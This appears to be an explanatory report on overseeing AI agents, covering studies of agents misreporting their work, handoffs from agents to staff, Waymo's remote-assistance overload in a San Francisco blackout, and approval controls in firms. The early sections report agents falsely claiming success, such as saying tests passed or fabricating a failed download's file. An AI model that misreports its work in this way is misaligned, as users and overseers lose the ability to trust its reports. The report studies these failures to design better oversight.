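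Developers do catch some false reports. For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which developers objected to something a coding agent had done. In 22.6% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by saying that a feature worked when the developer then replied that it didn't. Objections became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. The study can't count false reports that nobody noticed. It also includes nearly all the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed, so the two studies aren't independent.

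### When agents conceal a failure

An agent may have clear evidence of a failure and still report success. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents on simple tasks with obstacles such as a failed download, and the problem occurred across all of them. In one pattern, an agent made up the missing file's contents, saved the file and reported that the download had worked. A user who checked the folder would have found a file, but the harness's log would have shown the failed download.

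More recent models still do this, and the circumstances matter a great deal. For *DecepEval*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of each of 1,532 tasks. One was neutral, and the other added an inducement to misreport, such as a reward, a threat, conflicting demands or a system that didn't verify the agent's claims. A language model judged whether each agent had misrepresented the facts available to it, and agreed with human reviewers on 97 of 100 sampled cases.

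| Share of runs judged deceptive | Reporting tool results: neutral | With an inducement | Long tasks: neutral | With an inducement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.2% | 36.8% | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3% | 36.0% | 58.3% | 83.3% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.0% | 54.8% | 3.1% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.8% | 80.6% | 21.7% | 99.5% |

The researchers wrote the inducements to provoke misreporting, so those rates don't apply to ordinary use. But the conditions they describe are common at work. An office may well tell its agent that a deadline matters and then check only that every form has an attachment. A firm whose agent reports honestly in a trial without such conditions can't assume the agent will stay honest under them.

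Newer models aren't always more honest. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its code in 4.6% of tests, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Yet Anthropic describes the later Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed a developer's instructions to state things it knew to be false.

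The harness's log is a better basis for judging what happened because the agent doesn't write it. Ines's screen could attach the recorded payment call to the sentence "I've paid Hallam". The call shows only that the agent tried to pay, so the screen should also show the bank's reply. Such evidence of the outcome matters most for claims about results. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that an interface could mark any claimed result that no logged action checked. "All tests pass" would then carry a warning if the agent had run no tests.

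### Confident, fluent and human-like wording

The wording of a report can also affect whether people believe it. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy. They also cite research in which users preferred and trusted AI models that flattered them. These studies looked mainly at chatbots, so people may respond differently to an agent's report on its actions.

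Dhanorkar and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people were less likely to over-rely on an AI's answers when it expressed uncertainty. But such wording is useful only if it appears when the agent is more likely to be wrong. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar's team estimated that his agent gave a wrong reason for its actions 10% of the time, but he couldn't tell when because it always sounded confident. A standard warning under every message doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't show which parts are doubtful.

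Naming what is missing is more useful. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant preferred the checklist because it showed what the agent had failed to find, while the other summaries gave an impression of confidence. The team's final display also separated requirements that the evidence contradicted from those the agent couldn't check. These call for different responses, since Ines would reject an invoice with the wrong amount but might only need to look for a missing delivery note.

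The evidence on human-like style is weaker. In the drone experiment described earlier, people rated a human pilot more highly when they believed the pilot was a computer, so people don't always like an agent more when it is presented as human. Mitchell and colleagues also cite an argument that an agreeable tone and smooth conversation remove the friction people need to think independently. That is plausible, but none of these works isolates the effect of a human-like style on how well people check an agent's reports.

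A friendly first-person report can still make its gaps clear:

> Hallam's invoice matches the purchase order for £1,840. I couldn't find a delivery note, so I don't know whether all the boards arrived. I've sent the payment instruction, but the bank hasn't confirmed it yet.

Ines can ask the workshop about the boards and wait for the bank before she marks the invoice as paid. The harness can attach the purchase order, the search for the delivery note and the payment call, so she doesn't have to take the agent's word for any of them.

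## What makes a handoff from an agent to another person succeed?

Ines has followed the Hallam invoice since the morning, so a three-sentence report is enough for her. Tom, who has to settle the dispute over the split boards, knows nothing about the case yet. Handing the job to him takes six steps, and each can fail.

| Step | What should happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent recognises that it can't settle a dispute about timber | It keeps emailing Hallam until both firms are annoyed |
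| Choice of recipient | It picks Tom, who buys the timber | It picks Marek, who can't judge the boards |
| Transfer of context | Tom learns what has happened and what is still open | He gets forty emails and misses the due date |
| Acceptance of responsibility | Tom agrees to take over | He never opens the message, and the agent treats the job as finished |
| Notice to the customer or supplier | Hallam learns that Tom is in charge | Hallam keeps writing to the agent |
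| Return of the task | Tom settles the dispute and gives the payment back to the agent | The agent pays the original £1,840 instead of the reduced price |

Most of the evidence comes from customer service, where firms have been passing conversations from software to staff for years.

### Predicting when to transfer

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Time to Transfer*, treated when to hand off as a prediction problem, which they called *machine-human chatting handoff*. Their model labelled each message in a conversation in turn as "normal" or, if a person should take over, "transferable". It used the difficulty of the wording, the customer's emotional tone and repetition. A customer who asks the same question twice probably hasn't had an answer.

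They also needed a fairer way to score such a model. If the right moment is the sixth message and the model transfers at the fifth, standard measures count this as a complete miss, though the customer might not mind. Their score instead falls gradually with distance. In its simplest form, a transfer that is Δ messages away from the right moment scores

exp(−Δ² / 2T²)

where T sets how much error to tolerate. A transfer one message early scores 0.61 with T = 1 and 0.95 with T = 3. A further setting lets a firm penalise late transfers more than early ones if it cares more about customers' patience than about staff time. When a conversation needs no transfer, the model scores 1 for leaving it alone and 0 for transferring it.

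In a follow-up, *A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff* (2021), Liu, Song and colleagues trained one model to predict both the handoff and the customer's final rating. They used 13,540 conversations from the Chinese shopping site Taobao. In the larger of their two datasets, annotators had marked only 6.6% of messages as transferable, so a model that never transferred anyone would have labelled 93% of messages correctly. Conversations with later handoff points tended to get lower ratings. This doesn't prove that earlier transfers would have raised ratings, because the handoff points were where annotators thought a person should step in, and nobody tested the effect of a transfer at those points.

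### How agents decide now

The language model that writes an agent's replies can also propose a handoff, but some designers don't let it decide alone. The customer-service system in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) keeps a running record of clarifications and requests for a person, and applies fixed rules to that record to decide whether a proposed handoff goes ahead. This stops a single keyword from triggering a handoff, but badly chosen rules could delay a customer who plainly asks for a person and may have a legal right to one.

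In tests, some agents are good at deciding which customers need a person. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that questions customers in a regulated industry and routes them to the right team. More than 90% of its handoffs were warranted, and it made more than 90% of the handoffs that were needed. If both figures were exactly 90% and 100 of 1,000 customers needed a person, the agent would fail to transfer ten of them and would transfer ten others needlessly. When customers are in distress, failing to transfer someone who needs a person is the more serious error.

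A firm can't assume that another model would do as well. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) tested how well models weigh the risk of a mistake against the use of a person's time, as in the rule for approval requests. Some models overestimated their accuracy and kept cases they should have passed on, while others underestimated it and passed on cases they could have handled. The direction of the error also varied with the subject. Training a model to reason explicitly about its uncertainty, the harm from a mistake and the person's time brought its decisions close to the best possible, even on kinds of task not in the training data.

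An agent can also decide to transfer and then not do it. *SCOPE* (2026) checks separately whether the conversation warranted a transfer and whether the agent's last reply made one. Giving the customer a phone number or a link to a help page doesn't count, because the customer still has to start again. Saying that a member of staff will be in touch does count, so an agent could pass by promising a call that nobody has scheduled. A firm should therefore also check its own records for the ticket or the transfer.

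### What happened after 7,195 transfers at Alibaba

The largest test of what happens after a handoff is a field experiment from August 2024, reported in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). It involved 647 customer service workers at Alibaba's Taobao. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of them to supervise an agent that handled some standard enquiries, while they dealt with their other chats themselves. A monitoring algorithm passed a chat to the worker when the agent couldn't handle the question or the customer seemed frustrated, and workers could also step in on their own.

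The agent handled 11,069 chats, and about two-thirds ended up with the worker. The researchers compared each chat with a similar one that a worker in the other group handled from start to finish.

| How the chat ended | Share | Length | Customers who came back within a week | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm transferred it because the question was too hard | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
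| Algorithm transferred it because the customer was frustrated | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | 6 points more | 0.93 lower |
| Worker stepped in first | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | 3.2 points fewer (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |

Workers could rescue a chat when the agent simply couldn't handle it, but they did much worse once the customer was frustrated. They also seem to have tried less hard after those transfers, replying more slowly, sending fewer messages, and asking for less information than after other transfers. Wang and colleagues think the workers saw these chats as lost causes because the algorithm usually detected the frustration late.

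The comparison probably exaggerates the harm of a late transfer. Alibaba assigned workers at random, but it could not randomise which customers became frustrated. The matched chats came from customers with similar records and enquiries, many of whom may never have been angry. Customers also gave low ratings to chats that the agent finished alone, although they were no more likely to come back, so some may have disliked the agent's manner. Still, the results favour triggering a transfer at the first unanswered question rather than waiting until the customer is angry.

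### Choosing who receives the task

At Taobao each chat already had a worker assigned to it, so the agent didn't have to choose a recipient. An agent in an office does, and the reason for the transfer should guide its choice. Under the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for messages between people and agents, an agent that can't continue gives a category of reason, such as insufficient evidence, a conflict between policies or a limit on its authority. Software then passes the case to a suitable person or group. A case that lacks evidence should go to someone who can find the facts, and one that exceeds the agent's authority to someone with the power to decide. If the agent reports only that it has "low confidence", nobody can tell which of them is needed.

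A firm also has to decide whether the people who receive handoffs should also do other work. Wang and colleagues suggest that full-time supervisors might notice frustration earlier but would spend their days with annoyed customers and lose practice at ordinary cases. Workers in the experiment did both jobs, and ratings for the chats they handled themselves rose by 0.09 points.

### Customers avoid a stage that may pass them on

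Customers may try to get past an AI agent before it can help them. To study why, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, asked people to choose between two ways of getting a problem solved. They could wait in line for a live agent who always solved it, or they could use a chatbot with no wait, which solved it with a stated probability and otherwise sent them to wait for a live agent.

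If every stage takes 20 seconds, for example, the first route takes 40 seconds. With a chatbot that succeeds 75% of the time, the second takes 20 + 0.25 × 40 = 30 seconds on average. Each participant made 33 such choices, in three sets of 11, and sat through three of them in real time, so a bad choice could mean a longer wait. Someone who wanted only to save time would have picked the two-stage route an average of 5.5 times per set.

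The experiment had 597 participants after checks, divided among three versions:

- In one version, the second route always had two stages of known length, and neither route mentioned a chatbot. People chose the two-stage route 4.47 times out of 11 when stages were short and 4.32 times when they were twice as long. They disliked being passed on even when nothing was uncertain.
- In another, the first stage could succeed or fail. The average times were the same, but people chose the two-stage route significantly less often.
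- In the last, the screen also said that the first stage was a chatbot. This made no detectable difference when stages were short, and reduced use further when they were long.

Kagan and colleagues call this reluctance *gatekeeper aversion*. In separate tests where the chatbot and the live agent worked identically, people split almost evenly between them. Much of what looks like dislike of chatbots may therefore be dislike of being passed on. But when research assistants played the live agents in a later experiment, people avoided the chatbot more than when the screen merely labelled the two routes.

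The team then tested two remedies on another 427 people. Showing the average total time for each route increased chatbot use by up to 20 percentage points when stages were long, but made no clear difference when they were short. The second remedy was a chatbot that admitted when it couldn't solve a problem. In the choices where it saved time, it attracted five to ten percentage points more people than one that always offered an answer, right or wrong, but only when stages were short.

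A third remedy is to give people the chatbot couldn't help a shorter wait than those who went straight to the queue. Participants chose the chatbot more often when the wait after a failure was shorter. The researchers' model suggested that a 10% shorter wait could cut staffing costs by up to 14.7%, but they didn't test this in a real queue. Wording won't help much if the operators behind the agent are overloaded, and *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, the journal version of the study, concludes that a firm adding a chatbot also has to rethink its staffing and queues.

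### Telling customers that staff are involved

Some services put staff and software behind a single chat window, and customers may not know when a person is writing. *More Than a Bot?* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when the firm tells them. For two weeks in February 2019, a telecommunications company randomly assigned 8,966 customers to one of four versions of its chatbot, Lisa. Staff answered whenever the software identified a customer's request with less than 95% confidence.

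Some customers read in the welcome message that a "human colleague" would answer if Lisa couldn't. Some learned this only when a member of staff stepped in, some got both messages, and the rest got neither.

| What customers learned about staff | Words per customer message | Staff replies per chat | Staff time per chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.12 | 0.74 | 0.64 minutes |
| At the start | 8.75 | 1.03 | 0.88 minutes |
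| When staff stepped in | 7.21 | 1.02 | 0.90 minutes |
| Both times | 8.90 | 1.26 | 1.05 minutes |

The researchers suggest that people write more carefully when a person may read their messages, and that the software struggled with longer sentences. An online experiment with 288 people supported the first part: those who knew about the staff cared more about the impression they made and wrote longer messages. But longer messages can't be the whole explanation, because customers who learned about the staff only at the moment of transfer needed about as many staff replies as those who knew from the start, even though they wrote hardly any more words than those who never learned about the staff.

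The extra work raised the cost of staff involvement by 38–70%, and customers' problems were no more likely to be solved. These costs may be lower today because a language model can usually follow a full sentence, whereas Lisa matched each message to a fixed list of intentions. A fuller message also gives the next person more information.

There are good reasons to tell customers anyway. Most participants in the online experiment wanted to know, and said they would feel fooled if they found out later. Gnewuch and colleagues also cite an experiment by Huang and Dootson (2022), in which customers became more aggressive when they learned only after a chatbot had failed that they could reach an employee. It would be useful to tell customers at the start that staff can help. At the transfer, they could be told who is handling the case, how long the wait will be and whether they have to repeat anything.

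### Transcript, summary or structured note

The person taking over then needs to know what has happened, and commercial products provide this information in different ways. According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026), Microsoft's Copilot Studio passes on the conversation history with relevant data, Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole email thread, and Intercom's Fin can add a model-written summary.

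A full transcript leaves nothing out and works well when the conversation is short. The average Taobao chat had about 200 words, which takes a minute to read. But an agent that has worked on a task for hours may leave a log too long to read before the customer loses patience.

A free-form summary is quick to read, but the model chooses what to include, and the reader can't see what is missing. It can also contain false claims, like the reports that tests had passed when they had never run.

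A structured note has the same headings every time, so an empty one stands out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends five parts:

1. The original goal, word for word.
2. What the agent has done, what it tried without success and how things stand now.
3. Why it is handing over, with the evidence.
4. A saved state from which the agent can resume later.
5. Suggested next steps, clearly labelled as suggestions.

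A structured note with links to the transcript and the harness's log is a sensible combination, because the recipient can check any line that matters. Neither the guide nor the product documentation has data on how well people do with each format, and the best evidence on that comes from hospitals.

### The hospital trial

When doctors change shifts, one doctor hands over a ward of patients to another. I-PASS is a fixed order for doing this: *illness severity*, *patient summary*, *action list*, *situation awareness and contingency plans*, and *synthesis by receiver*. In the last step, the incoming doctor repeats back what they have understood, and the other doctor can correct it.

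*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) compares medical errors in the six months before and the six months after nine children's units in the United States and Canada adopted the program. It covers 10,740 admissions.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Unpreventable harm per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 |
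| Spoken handoff per patient | 2.4 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, while handoffs took no longer. Unpreventable harm stayed about the same, as one would expect if better communication was the cause. The doctors who classified each incident didn't know whether it came from before or after the change.

But the trial had no comparison group of hospitals that carried on as usual, and errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The programme also included a two-hour workshop, role-play, observation with feedback and a poster campaign. The results don't show how much of the improvement came from the note, from repeating back or from the training, so a firm that copies only the headings can't count on a 23% improvement.

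Later studies give more reasons for caution. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* compared about 1,000 surgical patients before I-PASS was introduced with a similar number afterward. It found no significant difference in readmissions or complications, although 60% of the staff who answered a survey thought errors had fallen. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* notes that the original trial involved trainees, so it is less clear how well the method lasts among experienced doctors.

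According to *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*, the method's most obvious weakness is that people stop following it. The paper cites a 2016 study by Clarke and colleagues in which an electronic form raised compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. An agent can fill in every heading every time, but the person who receives the note has to repeat it back, and is also the one most likely to be in a hurry.

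### Checking that the recipient understood

Zhu and colleagues found that the documentation for all three commercial products describes passing context to a person, but not testing whether that person understood it. In Clark and Brennan's terms, the handoffs include the presentation phase but not the acceptance phase. An Accept button doesn't establish understanding, since the person could press it without reading the context.

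Repeating the note back is better evidence, but Tom could just copy a sentence from the screen. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking recipients to explain what they have taken on, apply it and identify what is still unresolved. A question such as "What will you ask Hallam for, and by when?" does some of this in one line. Zhu and colleagues have not tested their proposal on real teams, and it would be tiresome for simple cases. It makes most sense when the recipient could do serious damage by misreading the note. This check can't catch an error in the note itself, because Tom and the agent would then agree on the same wrong fact.

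A recipient can understand a task without agreeing to do it. In CHAP, the sender proposes a handoff, which takes effect only when the recipient accepts. Until then, the agent should remain responsible for keeping things safe, for instance by holding the payment and finding someone else if Tom is away. Once Tom accepts, the harness should stop the agent from acting on the task, since otherwise he and the agent could make Hallam different offers.

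When Tom gives the task back, the agent needs a note too. The saved state that the *Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends lets the agent continue without starting again, but as with a takeover, it doesn't include anything Tom has changed, such as a lower price agreed by phone. The agent should therefore ask him what he changed, and check the amount and the account again before it pays.

### A handoff note for Tom

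| | |
|---|---|
| Urgency | The invoice is due on the 30th. If it's still unpaid then, Hallam may stop deliveries. |
| Original request | "Pay this week's Hallam Timber invoice." (Ines) |
| What has happened | Ines approved £1,840.00 for the oak at 11.20 today. At 15.40 she stopped the payment because half the boards are split. No money has gone out (bank record attached). Marek has confirmed Hallam's new account by phone. |
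| Why I'm passing this to you | Someone has to judge the boards and agree a remedy. I can't do the first and I'm not authorised to do the second. |
| What I don't know | Whether the boards were already split when they arrived, and whether Hallam has replacements in stock. |
| What you need to do | Agree replacements or a lower price with Hallam before the 30th. |
| If that doesn't work | If Hallam insists on full payment first, speak to Marek before agreeing. |
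| My suggestion | Send Hallam the workshop's photographs (attached) and ask for replacements. |
| What Hallam knows | Nothing yet. When you accept, I'll tell them that you're handling this and give them your number. |
| Before you accept | What will you ask Hallam for, and by when? |

Tom types "New boards by the 27th or half off". This matches the note, so he presses Accept, and the harness blocks the agent from paying the invoice. If he had typed "Find out why they haven't been paid", the agent could have pointed him to the split boards before he called anyone. If he had not accepted by ten the next morning, the note would have gone back to Ines and the payment would have stayed on hold.

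Hallam has no more oak and agrees to halve the price. Tom attaches the credit note and returns the task to the agent with the message "Pay £920, dispute settled". The agent checks the figure against the credit note and sends Ines a new approval request, because the one she approved that morning was for £1,840.

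## What happens when agents send more questions than operators can answer?

Tom could settle the timber dispute because only one agent needed him that afternoon. When hundreds of agents share a few dozen operators, even a well-worded question may not be answered in time. The best-documented case is Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, whose cars send questions to staff in remote operations centres.

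### How a Waymo car gets advice

The car and the operator communicate mainly through questions and answers:

1. The car meets something ambiguous. In an example from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), traffic cones stand in an unusual pattern, and the car asks which lane they close.
2. Software assigns the request to a free operator who is certified for that kind of question.
3. The operator looks at live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, then answers. For harder problems, the operator can propose a lane or a path.
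4. The car checks the advice against the current state of the road, and follows it, delays it or rejects it.
5. The operator returns to the pool and takes a request from another car.

When a Waymo car asks an operator a question, it is an escalation rather than a handoff, because the car remains in control of the driving throughout. Ryan McNamara (2026), Waymo's head of operations, writes in a letter to a US senator that a car may ask even when it could confidently continue. He adds that the cars resolve the vast majority of their questions themselves before an operator replies.

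Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that on 17 February 2026 about 70 operators were on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per operator. The operators don't watch the cars continuously, so the ratio can work as long as few cars need an answer at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but sometimes a car first asked an operator to confirm that it should go. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and later conceded that they needed to change to suit its current scale.

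Waymo (2026) described the sequence in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic signals were dark by noon, and the cars handled the outages for several hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above their usual volume and replies slowed. The cars were designed to wait for an answer, so some stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion. At about 5.55 pm, Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up its efforts to park or recall the cars.

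Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, the car couldn't proceed without outside help. Waymo points out that some of these stops had causes other than slow replies, such as ordinary traffic jams. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo also blamed the surge for delays on the hotline that emergency services use to get cars moved. At least three cars got in the way of those services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes a dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold.

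Waymo has since made two changes, both specific to dead traffic signals. A sudden rise in requests about them now triggers an internal alert, so staff can react sooner. Staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars the context they lacked and reduces the number of requests. Marking a blackout would not have helped with the flooding that disrupted service in November 2026. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that Waymo paused its service there again after several cars couldn't get through flooded streets and caused jams.

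### How the backlog grows

Operators can fall behind quickly. Suppose 70 operators each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they answer 140 a minute. If 180 requests arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 40 a minute. After ten minutes, 400 requests are waiting, and a new one waits almost three minutes (400 ÷ 140) before an operator opens it.

The delay also continues after the surge in requests ends. If arrivals then fall to 100 a minute, the operators can clear only 40 old requests a minute, and the backlog takes another ten minutes to disappear. The backlog can't grow forever, because a car waiting for an answer sends no new requests, but it stops growing only once much of the fleet is standing still.

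On an ordinary day, this team would appear to have more than enough operators. Suppose an average of 100 requests arrive per minute and each car's need for help is unrelated to the others'. The number of requests would then typically vary by about ten either way (the square root of 100), and it would exceed 140 in fewer than one minute in 10,000.

During a power cut, the assumption that requests are unrelated no longer holds. Suppose 800 cars in the dark area each reach a dead signal every two minutes and ask for confirmation at one in five. That adds 80 requests a minute to the usual 100, enough to produce the queue above. The firm could keep 20 more operators on duty for such a day. It could also change the rule so that cars ask at only one dead signal in 20, which would cut the total to 120 a minute and prevent a queue.

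Waymo's 7,000 crossings averaged about 11 a minute over the eleven hours, far fewer than the 400 in the example. The queue may have formed because the crossings were bunched into the early evening, because answers took longer than 30 seconds, or because few operators were certified for that question. The filing includes neither request counts nor reply times, so outsiders can't tell which.

The order in which operators answer requests also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written before Waymo had explained the jams, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated that poor sorting of requests could create longer delays than the shortage of operators alone. Pictures from that night show some cars blocking others. If an operator first answers a car that is stuck behind another waiting car, neither car can move. Answering requests strictly in order of arrival will often cause this problem.

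### What the car does while it waits

Waymo has given different accounts of what its cars do while they wait for an operator. McNamara writes that the car keeps making decisions while an operator considers its question, whereas according to the filing, cars at dark signals wait until an operator has dealt with the request. Both can be true if the default behavior depends on the type of question. During a surge, that default determines what most of the fleet does, because few cars get a prompt answer.

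Other companies describe safer defaults. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* that the company's driverless trucks make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if nobody answers them. Smith argues that a car may not belong in the industry's category for cars that need no human to take over if it pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't.

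The right default when no operator answers depends on the question. A self-driving car at a junction where the traffic lights are out can usually stop, look and take its turn, as human drivers do, and staying put would block everyone behind it. Waiting is safer at a stopped school bus, because driving on could kill a child and waiting delays the car by only a few seconds.

### The school bus in Austin

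On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the preliminary account of a US safety investigation, the car sent an operator the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The operator answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's two stop arms were still out. Five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

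The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause or said why the operator answered "No". The compound question may have contributed, because "No" could mean either that this isn't a school bus or that its signals aren't active.

The case also weakens the reassurance that the car can reject bad advice, because the car is least able to do so when it most needs help. It can reject a path if it detects a cyclist in the way, but it has much less basis for rejecting the answer to a factual question that it asked because it was unsure of the fact.

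Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that this operator was in a hurry. Still, speed and accuracy can conflict, and Waymo measures its operators on both correctness and handling time. In the queue example, cutting each answer from 30 seconds to 20 would raise capacity to 210 a minute and remove the backlog. A manager under pressure might welcome the faster answers without noticing that more were wrong.

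The problem with school buses goes beyond this one answer. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update in December 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the US road safety regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026.

### Senator Markey's investigation

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. The results, which his office published on 31 March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), concern three main issues.

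None of the companies would say how often operators help their cars. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of the car's ability because the car resolves most of them alone. Markey's office suspects that frequent help would undermine the claim that the cars drive themselves.

Waymo's other figures show that operators can't be secretly driving the cars most of the way. Seventy operators on duty around the clock supply about 706,000 minutes a week for about 400,000 trips, so they can spend at most 1.8 minutes per trip on average. But that average doesn't show whether enough operators are free at five o'clock during a power cut. To judge that, the public would need peak request numbers and waiting times.

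Waymo was the only company with operators overseas. About half of its operators work in the Philippines, where they need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Waymo replied that it trains them on local US road rules and that only staff in the United States handle the most complex emergencies. Markey's office cites the school bus incident as a reason for concern and asks whether the operator involved held a US licence. The NTSB places that operator in Michigan, so overseas staffing can't explain the operator's answer.

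Average one-way transmission delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and the longest worst case any company gave was half a second. Waymo's median was 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Markey's office considers such differences a safety risk without a federal standard. The companies replied that the car itself handles anything urgent, such as braking to avoid a collision.

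When operators are overloaded, transmission time is only a small part of the wait, so a legal limit on it alone would not have helped the cars in San Francisco. In the queue example, a request waits almost three minutes, more than 300 times as long as half a second. Markey had also asked how long a car waits for a human to begin responding to its request, which would include time in the queue. Waymo said that the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average and gave no worst case.

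### How many agents can one person supervise?

Researchers in robotics call this number the *fan-out*. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich estimated it from how long a machine can work alone and how long each interaction takes:

fan-out = (time working alone + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

If an agent works for ten minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one person could in theory supervise 10.5 ÷ 0.5 = 21 such agents, a number called the fan-out. If the person also needs 30 seconds to remember what the agent was doing, the fan-out falls to 11 ÷ 1 = 11. For a coding agent that works for half an hour and then needs five minutes of review, it is 35 ÷ 5 = 7.

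The formula assumes that agents need help one at a time. In a 2008 study of people supervising several drones, Cummings and Mitchell added the time that drones lose while waiting for an operator who is busy or hasn't noticed that they need help, which lowers the estimate. According to standard queueing theory, waits can grow sharply when requests arrive at random and vary in length. If requests take 30 seconds on average, a new request waits an average of two minutes when a single operator is busy 80% of the time, and nine and a half minutes when the operator is busy 95% of the time.

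A large pool of operators copes much better than a small one with random variation in the number of questions, because somebody is usually free. This is a good reason for a firm to share operators among its agents, but sharing does little when one event makes all the agents ask at once. Cummings told Insurance Journal (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025) that the power cut showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance.

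None of this establishes how many office agents one person can safely supervise. Fan-out depends on the task, and it measures whether a person can keep up, not whether their answers are right.

### Surges among software agents

A single event can also make many software agents ask for help at once. Suppose a firm has 200 purchasing agents and a large supplier changes its order form overnight. By nine o'clock, all 200 may have asked the same question. Unlike a taxi, most of them can wait without blocking anyone, but orders with a morning deadline will fail while an operator works through the list.

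Waymo's blackout marker suggests a better approach, in which an operator answers once and the harness passes the answer to every agent with the same question. The harness could also rank the remaining questions by deadline and potential harm, and withdraw any that an agent has since resolved. Zoox told Markey that it makes fewer robotaxis available when its operators get too busy. A harness could similarly stop agents from starting new orders until the backlog clears. Stop requests and urgent calls need their own staff so that they aren't left on hold, as San Francisco's dispatchers were.

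If the operator misreads the new form, all 200 agents that receive the shared answer will repeat the mistake, so it would be sensible to try the answer on one small order first.

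## How do organisations turn these dialogues into oversight?

When an operator's wrong answer goes out to 200 agents, it stays in use until somebody notices, and the operator may never hear what happened. To oversee its agents, a firm needs several things that no single conversation provides: rules about who decides what, settings that users can't loosen, records of each approval, reviews of past cases and a way to report incidents.

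### Following one decision through the firm

When Hallam's invoice gave an unfamiliar bank account, the agent asked Marek because the joinery has a rule about such accounts. A usable rule specifies a kind of decision that software can recognise, who makes that decision, who deputises for them and what happens if nobody answers. The joinery's rule might read: "If a payment would go to an account we've never paid, Marek decides. If he's away, the owner decides. Until then, the payment waits." A rule such as "escalate anything unusual" would leave the agent to judge what is unusual.

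The agent can ignore the rule unless the harness enforces it, and neither Ines nor the agent should be able to switch it off. Ines can tighten the limits, for example by asking to approve every payment over £200, but only the owner can loosen them. Without this restriction, a firm's controls depend on each user's habits, and people often start Claude Code with permission checks off. The rule also has to cover other ways to reach the same result, since a limit on bank transfers doesn't stop the agent from using the company card.

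When Marek confirms the account, the harness should record his answer, the question he saw, the full account number, his name, the time and how he checked. It can then compute a *fingerprint* of the approved details, a short code that changes if any of them changes, and run a payment only if its details produce the same fingerprint. If one digit of the account number changes after Marek's answer, the harness requests confirmation again.

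Marek confirmed an account and Ines approved an amount, so the payment needs both records. Otherwise each could assume the other had checked everything. When Hallam later cut the price to £920, Marek's confirmation still applied but Ines's approval didn't.

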